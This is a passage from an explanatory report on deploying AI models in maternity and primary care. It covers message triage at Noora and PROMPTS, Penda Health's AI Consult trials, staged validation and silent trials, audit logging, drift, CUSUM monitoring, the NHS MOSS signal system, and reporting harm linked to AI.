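| Positive predictive value | 65% | 59% | 62% |

Most of the improvement came from writing down the clinicians' rules, since the model did about as well when it applied them itself. But the separate program lets staff see which step failed. In one case, the system missed a pregnant woman's blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she was enrolled under general health. Clinicians can correct that by widening the rule.

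The new system still missed 19% of emergencies. Noora's nurses answer the messages themselves, so a missed emergency may wait longer but still reaches a person. The same miss rate would be much more dangerous in a service that sends answers automatically.

Noora began using the system in June 2026, and it has since sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. Live messages may be easier to sort, or busy nurses may leave some false alarms uncorrected. Jagga and colleagues report no increase in missed emergencies, but this finding depends on nurses noticing and reporting them.

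Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch without running a full evaluation for each one. A service that works this way should at least test each new rule on stored messages before using it, because a rule that is too broad could flood the helpdesk with false alarms.

### Evaluations of recent models

The Noora test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is already old. As of early December 2026, no published evaluation appears to have tested the newest models on obstetric triage.

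The largest recent comparison with clinicians covers general care. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and Mateen, 2026) compared answers from several models with those of local clinicians in Rwanda. According to a summary by CHW Central (2026), a library of research on community health workers, the models generally gave better answers to more than 5,000 questions from health workers, though they did slightly worse in the local language. The evaluators seem to have favoured the models' longer, more structured answers. For a woman who is bleeding, a long answer may be worse if it makes the instruction to go to hospital harder to find.

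The GPT-4o test on pictures of CTG traces, mentioned at the start, is now only of historical interest because it used seven traces and a model that has long been superseded.

Changing a model's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The wording of the assistant's standing instructions affected how often it deflected questions and how many key facts its answers included. A service should therefore retest its system whenever someone edits the instructions.

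### Choosing which answers to review

Reviewing a small random sample of automated answers is a poor way to find rare dangerous ones. Suppose 1 in 500 is dangerous and a nurse reviews 100 chosen at random:

chance of missing every dangerous answer = (499/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

If PROMPTS had that error rate, about 17 of its 8,400 automated answers a day would be dangerous, and the nurse would usually find none. She would have to review about 1,500 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

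She can find dangerous answers much more efficiently by concentrating on messages that mention symptoms such as bleeding, headache, fever or reduced movement but still received an automated answer. Suppose these make up 10% of automated answers and include 80% of the dangerous ones. Then 1.6% of the answers in that group are dangerous, or about 1 in 63.

| How the nurse chooses 100 answers | Chance of missing every dangerous one |
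|---|---|
| At random from all automated answers | 82% |
| 80 from the high-risk group and 20 from the rest | 27% |
| All from the high-risk group | 20% |

The mixed sample is the best choice, despite its slightly higher chance of a miss. Only the 20 answers from the rest could reveal a danger sign missing from the symptom list, such as a local phrase for waters breaking. The high-risk group should also include messages in languages the model handles badly and messages from women who write again soon after an answer.

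A second language model could screen every automated answer and pass doubtful ones to a nurse. This would cover far more messages than a nurse could check alone, but the two models may make the same mistakes, so the nurse would still need to review her own sample of answers.

### Language, literacy and shared phones

Women often mix languages and spell words as they sound. Many Indian women type Hindi or Telugu in the Roman alphabet. Jagga and colleagues cite *Script Gap* (2025), which found that typing this way can lower a model's performance by up to 24 points on F1, a score out of 100 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. A service therefore has to measure missed emergencies separately for each language and script.

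Short messages may also lack the detail needed for a decision. *Script Gap* tested instructions that let the model answer "insufficient information" but told it to choose "emergency" if it was unsure between the two, which is a sensible default. When the model reports insufficient information, the service should ask the woman a specific question, such as how much she is bleeding, and have a person follow up if she does not reply.

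Text-based chatbots exclude women who cannot read. Foo and colleagues suggest voice interfaces for them, and Jacaranda is piloting one. According to The Agency Fund, mixed languages and dialects made Swahili speech harder to process accurately in early tests. The software should repeat each symptom back and ask the woman to confirm it, because a misheard symptom would leave every later step relying on wrong information.

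In the PROMPTS trial, about one woman in ten relied on someone else's phone, and the trial excluded women with no access to a phone. On a shared phone, a husband or mother-in-law may read a reply about contraception or violence. The software may also answer one woman's question using another woman's stage of pregnancy. A service can ask at enrolment who else uses the phone and which topics are safe to text about. Helpdesk staff should check who has answered before they mention a symptom.

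### When the helpdesk is full

If staff answer messages in the order they arrive, a woman who is bleeding may wait behind hundreds of questions about diet. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, says this is the main reason PROMPTS sorts messages by urgency. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* that an earlier version of the sorting software reduced the helpdesk's workload by about 12%.

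Sorting does not help once urgent messages alone exceed what staff can handle. If 840 women a day each need a five-minute call, the calls would take 70 hours, which is again about all the time a dozen staff have. Messages also arrive unevenly, so queues would form even with more staff.

A woman must not have to wait for a phone call before she is first told to seek care. The software can send a fixed text that clinicians have approved, such as "Bleeding in pregnancy can be serious. Go to the nearest hospital now. Do not wait for us to call." If nobody has phoned her within a set time, the software should alert a named backup, such as the midwife on duty at a partner hospital. Only a clinician should be able to change the threshold for flagging messages, because managers may be tempted to flag fewer to shorten the queue.

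Hospitals can also be full. *Digital Health Interventions in Emergency Obstetric and Newborn Care Services* found that the most common barrier to digital health projects was a shortage of emergency resources, including skilled staff, medicines and ambulances. A helpdesk needs an up-to-date list of which hospitals can perform caesareans or give blood transfusions, or it may send a woman to one that cannot treat her.

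### A model that checks the clinician's notes

A language model can also work in the background while a clinician sees the patient, much like the silent second reader described earlier. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested this in general primary care. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of its care.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to a language model each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the check found no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open, and a red pop-up shows a serious concern that the clinician must read and acknowledge. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

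*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda, which gave an AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped to analyse it. The doctors judged only the written notes, which the tool may have improved more than the care itself.

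At first, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. That share fell to 20% after Penda introduced coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. Among clinicians who could not see the alerts, it stayed at about 40%.

In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool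 may have had a modest benefit or none.

The two studies also show why it matters how cases are sampled. Penda had audited 100 random cases from an early version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could score, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of these cases, and the experts thought the clinician's decision to follow or ignore it was justified in only 28%.

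The trial excluded routine antenatal visits, so it provides only indirect evidence for maternity care. The design could still suit an antenatal clinic. If a midwife recorded a severe headache and a blood pressure of 165 but booked a routine appointment, a red alert could stop her before the woman went home. The alert could not help if the midwife never asked about headaches.

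## Testing before use and checking performance afterwards

Penda's experience showed that a small early check can easily miss rare faults, so a hospital should test a model in stages and keep measuring its performance after staff start to rely on it.

Testing an AI system before use and checking its performance afterwards is a different job from watching individual labours. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews many cases together and changes the model, the task or the staffing. A midwife who rejects one false alert can't tell from it whether false alerts have doubled since the last software update.

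### The order of work

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it can learn that the stage before could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Runs the model on its own past births | Whether the supplier's accuracy figures hold for its patients |
| Silent trial | Runs the model on live patients and hides the output from the staff who treat them | Whether live data arrive complete and on time, and how many alerts to expect |
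| Limited use | Shows the output to trained staff on one ward | How staff respond, and whether interventions rise |
| Routine use with monitoring | Extends the model to the whole unit and keeps measuring | Rare harms and slow changes |

To validate the model locally, the hospital needs births that the supplier did not use to build it. About 100 affected babies are enough to measure sensitivity to within roughly ten percentage points. At INFANT's rate of acidaemia, finding that many takes about 870 babies with a recorded cord pH, or about four months of records in a unit with 4,000 births a year.

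A model can perform better on old records than it would in practice. For example, staff may have entered a diagnosis of diabetes after the birth, so the model would have information in the test that it would lack during a real labour. A silent trial removes this advantage because the model can use only what is in the system when it makes each prediction.

The team behind Stanford's maternity early warning system hid the alerts at first, which let it correct the rules that produced too many alerts before nurses learned to ignore them. A silent trial like this should also measure missed emergencies, which Stanford's did not.

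A silent trial can have its own stopping rule. For example, a hospital that measured the model's sensitivity at 70% in validation might stop the trial if the model flags fewer than ten of the first 20 affected babies. A model that still had 70% sensitivity would fail this test less than 2% of the time, but one that had fallen to 50% would fail it only 41% of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that sensitivity has held up, and the trial should continue until it includes many more affected babies.

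Limited use tests the staff and the model together. Santangelo and colleagues recommend a gradual start with trained users, a clear scope and explicit rules for overrides. The hospital should write its stopping rules before this stage begins, because people who have spent months installing a system will find reasons to continue. It might pause the model for any of these reasons:

- a baby or mother suffers serious harm and the model may have contributed
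- staff answer more than one in ten urgent alerts late for two weeks running
- the number of alerts stays above the agreed daily limit
- a review finds that alerts have led to unnecessary caesareans

Each unit should choose its own exact limits. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend that hospitals plan how staff will work if they have to pause a model. They also recommend that one team deploys the model and another oversees it, with as few people as possible on both. A small hospital may find this hard, but it should at least give the power to stop the model to someone who didn't choose it.

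### Why a successful model can look inaccurate

Once staff can see the alerts, accuracy becomes harder to measure. If a midwife responds to a correct alert by reducing oxytocin and the baby is born healthy, a simple audit would count the alert as a false alarm.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 babies would be born with acidaemia if nobody acted on the model's warnings. The model flags 70 of those 100, along with 90 healthy babies. The figures in the table depend on how many of the 70 cases staff then prevent.

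| Flagged cases that staff prevent | Babies born with acidaemia | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70% | 44% |
| Half | 65 | 54% | 22% |
| All | 30 | 0% | 0% |

The model is equally good in every row. In the last row, it has helped staff prevent 70 cases of acidaemia, yet a naive audit would make it look useless. Retraining on these records would be worse than misjudging the model from them, because the new model would tend to predict good outcomes for the most dangerous traces.

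An alert can also affect the outcome used to judge whether it was correct. If a doctor sends a healthy baby to the neonatal unit because of a high score, and the hospital counts admissions as poor outcomes, the audit will record the false alarm as a correct prediction. Cord pH is less prone to this error, provided staff measure it in every baby, not only those the model flagged.

The simplest protection is to use accuracy figures from the silent trial as the baseline. These figures are still slightly distorted, because staff will have treated some problems they noticed without the model. After launch, experts can judge each sampled alert using only the trace and notes up to that alert, without knowing how the baby did. The hospital should also record any treatment that followed an alert. Babies born healthy after treatment should be counted separately, because nobody knows what would have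 happened without it.

Hiding alerts for a random share of women, as the INFANT trial did, would give the clearest comparison. A hospital could justify this only in an approved trial, while it was still uncertain whether the alerts helped.

### What to log

These audits are possible only if the system keeps the right records from the first day:

- every score, including those too low to trigger an alert
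- the model's version and alert threshold at the time
- the data it used, including any gaps and how the software filled them
- the clinician's own judgement, and whether it came before or after the output
- any override and the reason for it
- the times of the alert, the first response and any treatment
- the outcomes for the mother and the baby

Hospitals are most likely to leave out the low scores, but without them no one can work out how many sick babies the model missed. The software version also matters, because an investigator who reruns a trace through a later version may get a different score from the one the midwife saw.

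Santangelo and colleagues add that logs need synchronised clocks, secure storage and a set retention period. They also warn against using logs for indiscriminate surveillance of clinicians. This is a practical as well as an ethical concern, because if managers use override records to discipline individuals, midwives may stop overriding or enter whatever reason attracts least attention. A short menu of reasons, with space for a comment, is more likely to produce honest answers.

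### Comparing groups of women

An overall sensitivity of 70% could mean 75% for most women and 45% for a minority. Joyce and colleagues cite research in which sepsis and other risk models underestimated risk in patients who were not white, so those patients got fewer alerts and were helped later. Deleting ethnicity from the data does not solve this, because other information may act as a proxy for it, and the hospital then can't see how performance differs between ethnic groups.

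The audit should therefore report sensitivity, false alarms, calibration, abstentions and response times for each of these:

- **Ethnicity**, using the woman's own description where possible.
- **Language**, recorded as whether she needed an interpreter. A trace does not depend on language, but a risk score may use symptoms she could not explain, and staff may respond to her more slowly.
- **Gestation**, with preterm babies separate from those at term.
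- **Site**, since two hospitals in one trust may use different monitors.

Small numbers are the main difficulty in measuring performance by group. If a group accounts for 8% of 4,000 births, it will include about 37 babies with acidaemia a year. If the measured sensitivity is 60%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 76%. Checking many groups also produces false alarms, because about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance. A unit can combine several years of data or share data with other hospitals, but it should not wait for statistical proof before reading the notes of the missed cases.

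Treatment can also distort these comparisons. If staff act faster on alerts for English-speaking women, more of their babies will be born well, and the model will seem less accurate for them than for women who get slower help. Accuracy figures therefore have to be reported with response times.

### Drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance after it goes live. The model itself may be the same while everything around it changes.

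New monitors can filter the heart-rate signal differently or fill gaps that the old ones left blank. A software update can alter the model, the monitor or the way the records system stores a due date. If clinical practice changes and a unit starts inducing labour earlier, its model will be used on more women receiving oxytocin than it was in testing, and the share of affected babies may shift even if the model still ranks them correctly by risk.

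Measures that do not depend on outcomes usually show drift first. Each week, the unit can plot the average baseline heart rate, the share of missing signal, the share of labours flagged and the number of abstentions. A sudden step on the day of an update is easy to see, but a unit that compares each month only with the previous one may never notice a gradual change. The charts should therefore also show the values from the silent trial.

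Joyce and colleagues say hospitals should require suppliers to disclose any update that could affect safety. Santangelo and colleagues want the AI validated again after any material update. A hospital could run the old and new versions side by side, without using the results in care, and examine the cases where they disagree. It should also be careful about making its own changes, because these can alter a device's intended use and bring new regulatory duties.

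### A cumulative-sum chart for poor outcomes

The unit also needs to know whether more babies are coming to harm. Monthly percentages are unreliable when poor outcomes are rare, because two or three cases can double the rate by chance. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the evidence birth by birth.

In this example, the normal rate of poor outcomes is 0.7%, as in INFANT, and the unit wants to detect a rise by half, to 1.05%. Each birth changes the total according to how much better the higher rate explains the result:

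poor outcome: ln(0.0105 / 0.007) ≈ +0.405

any other birth: ln(0.9895 / 0.993) ≈ −0.0035

The total cannot fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't hide a later problem. The unit investigates when the total reaches 4.

About 115 good births cancel out one poor outcome. At the normal rate there is one poor outcome in every 143 births, so the total tends to sink back to zero. At 1.05% there is one in every 95, and the total tends to climb:

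average rise per birth = (0.0105 × 0.405) − (0.9895 × 0.0035) ≈ 0.00076

births needed to reach 4 = 4 / 0.00076 ≈ 5,200

A unit with 4,000 births a year would take almost 16 months. By then about 55 babies would have had a poor outcome, compared with 36 at the normal rate. This simple estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the floor at zero shortens the average wait to about 4,100 births, or just over a year.

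Lowering the alarm threshold to 2 would cut the average wait to about five months, but a unit with no problem would have a false alarm about once every two years instead of once every 20. That may be a good trade if an alarm leads only to a quick review of cases. Ten similar units that used the same model could pool their data and reach 5,200 births in about seven weeks, though a fault at only one of them would be harder to detect in the pooled data.

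Outcome charts are therefore too slow to be the only check on a model. Response times and overrides give earlier warning because alerts are much more frequent than the outcomes being charted. At INFANT's alert rates, a ward monitoring twelve women would have about 130 red alerts a month. If the share answered late rose from 10% to 20%, the change would be noticeable within a month. A rise in overrides may mean that the model has become less accurate or that staff have lost trust in it. A fall in overrides to almost none is also worth investigating, since staff may have stopped checking the model's output.

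### The NHS Maternity Outcomes Signal System

England now applies a similar chart to every NHS maternity service through the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS). MOSS followed an investigation into poor care in East Kent and, according to NHS England's *Board committee updates*, launched in November 2025. It monitors the overall safety of care in labour and was not designed to monitor AI.

MOSS counts stillbirths and deaths within 28 days of birth among babies born at term, because poor care is more often a cause of these deaths than of deaths among preterm babies. The data come from birth notifications that hospitals already submit, and the charts update daily. NHS England planned to expand the count during 2026 to include moderate and severe brain injury from lack of oxygen.

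The method, set out in NHS England's *Annex 4*, compares each hospital site with the national rate and looks for a doubling:

new total = old total + number of deaths − K

K = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀)

Here μ₀ is the number of deaths expected at the national rate and μ₁ is twice that number. For a site with six expected deaths a year, μ₀ is 0.5 a month and K is about 0.72. A month without a death lowers the total by 0.72, and a month with two raises it by 1.28.

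The chart has an amber threshold and a higher red one, with average run lengths of 20 and 100. This means that a site with no problem would still cross the amber threshold once every 20 steps on average, and the red one once every 100. If each step is a month, 100 such sites would produce about five false amber signals every month. NHS England describes the thresholds as giving 95% and 99% confidence that the increase is real, which is easy to misread as the share of signals that are real. That share depends on how many sites have a problem, just as a test's positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is.

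NHS England's *Annex 5* accepts that some checks will find nothing wrong and compares MOSS to a smoke alarm. It also explains that MOSS does not adjust for ethnicity or deprivation because giving some deaths less weight could stop a site from signalling and hide poor care. Sites with both neonatal intensive care and cardiac surgery may signal more often because they deliver more babies with serious abnormalities, but they still have to investigate.

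A signal triggers an automatic email and a "critical safety check". The site's senior midwifery, obstetric, neonatal and operational leaders have eight working days to complete the check with labour ward staff and get approval from a board executive. After a red signal, someone from outside the trust must also review it. NHS England's *Annex 1* (2025) lists the questions, which cover the previous three months. They include whether staff assess new arrivals within 15 minutes, whether the most urgent caesareans usually happen within 30 minutes of the decision, whether 90% of staff have attended fetal monitoring training, and whether there were staff shortages.

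If the check finds a new problem, or a known one without a plan, the leaders must meet the board within four weeks and agree a plan within eight. The board must also discuss any safety issue at its next public meeting.

None of the questions is about software, so a hospital that uses a trace-reading model could complete the check without considering whether a recent update had contributed to the deaths. The hospital can use the form's section for additional information to list the models in use, any changes to them, and the scores and alerts for each baby who died.

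Evidence that MOSS works is still limited. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) reports that, on past data, MOSS would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, where serious failures later came to light. This is encouraging, but the announcement does not give the number of signals at other hospitals or how much earlier the warnings would have come. A safety midwife at Cambridge, one of the pilot sites, said the checks had brought staff together and encouraged senior leaders to visit the ward.

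NHS England promised to publish a national report twice a year, but no national results appear to have come out by early December 2026. Oxford University Hospitals' *Perinatal Quality Oversight Model Report* (2026) records no signals up to the end of June, and Lavery's *Maternity & Neonatal Trust Board Safety Report* (2026) records none at another trust. The lack of signals at these two trusts means little, because about two-thirds of ordinary sites would have had no false amber signal in the first eight months.

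East Kent may provide a harder test of MOSS. *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) describes an independent review which found that eight babies stillborn there between June 2025 and March 2026 might have survived with better care. MOSS was running for roughly the last five of those months. The national report should state whether MOSS signalled, how soon, and what the safety check found.

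### Reporting harm from AI

Staff can use charts to spot changes and incident reports to learn how a particular woman or baby came to harm. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. Kiely and colleagues relied on such reports to review deaths linked to CTG monitors.

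In Britain, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA. Staff and patients can report them through its Yellow Card scheme, which covers software as well as drugs. NHS staff in England also record safety events in a national database. A separate national programme investigates certain deaths and severe brain injuries among babies born at term after labour. A report may reach one of these bodies without the others learning that a model was involved.

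Joyce and colleagues explain why many AI-related events are never reported. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they seldom know that a hospital has used AI. Clinicians may not know either, particularly when a supplier has added a model to familiar software, so they may blame a colleague or the patient's condition. Frequent updates make errors harder to trace, and a mistake that a nurse catches in time often goes unreported.

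American regulation leaves another gap. Several federal agencies share responsibility, and software for administration or clinical notes may fall outside federal rules altogether. If a language model left a penicillin allergy out of a maternity patient's summary, its maker might have no duty to report the error to the FDA.

Duke's hospitals have added an AI flag to their ordinary safety report form. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer, a member of the AI oversight team and the people responsible for that model join the usual investigation. A separate register collects problems that have not caused a safety event, such as a confusing display. Managers can then see the number and severity of reports for each model and location.

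This is a sensible design because staff don't have to learn a second reporting system. But Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works for Duke's AI oversight programme, give no figures showing that it finds more harm. The flag also depends on the reporter knowing that AI was involved. A hospital could fix this by having each new report automatically list every model that had scored the woman or baby in the previous day.

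Hospitals may still be reluctant to share what they find, because an admission that a model missed a sick baby could become evidence in a lawsuit. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for hospitals that share safety information. Such protection would have to let families find out what happened to their own child. The white paper also describes a radiology registry that automatically collects results from AI tools at many hospitals and can reveal trends that one hospital would miss. A maternity version could record the model's version with each outcome, so that if an update caused a fault at one hospital, the others could check for it.
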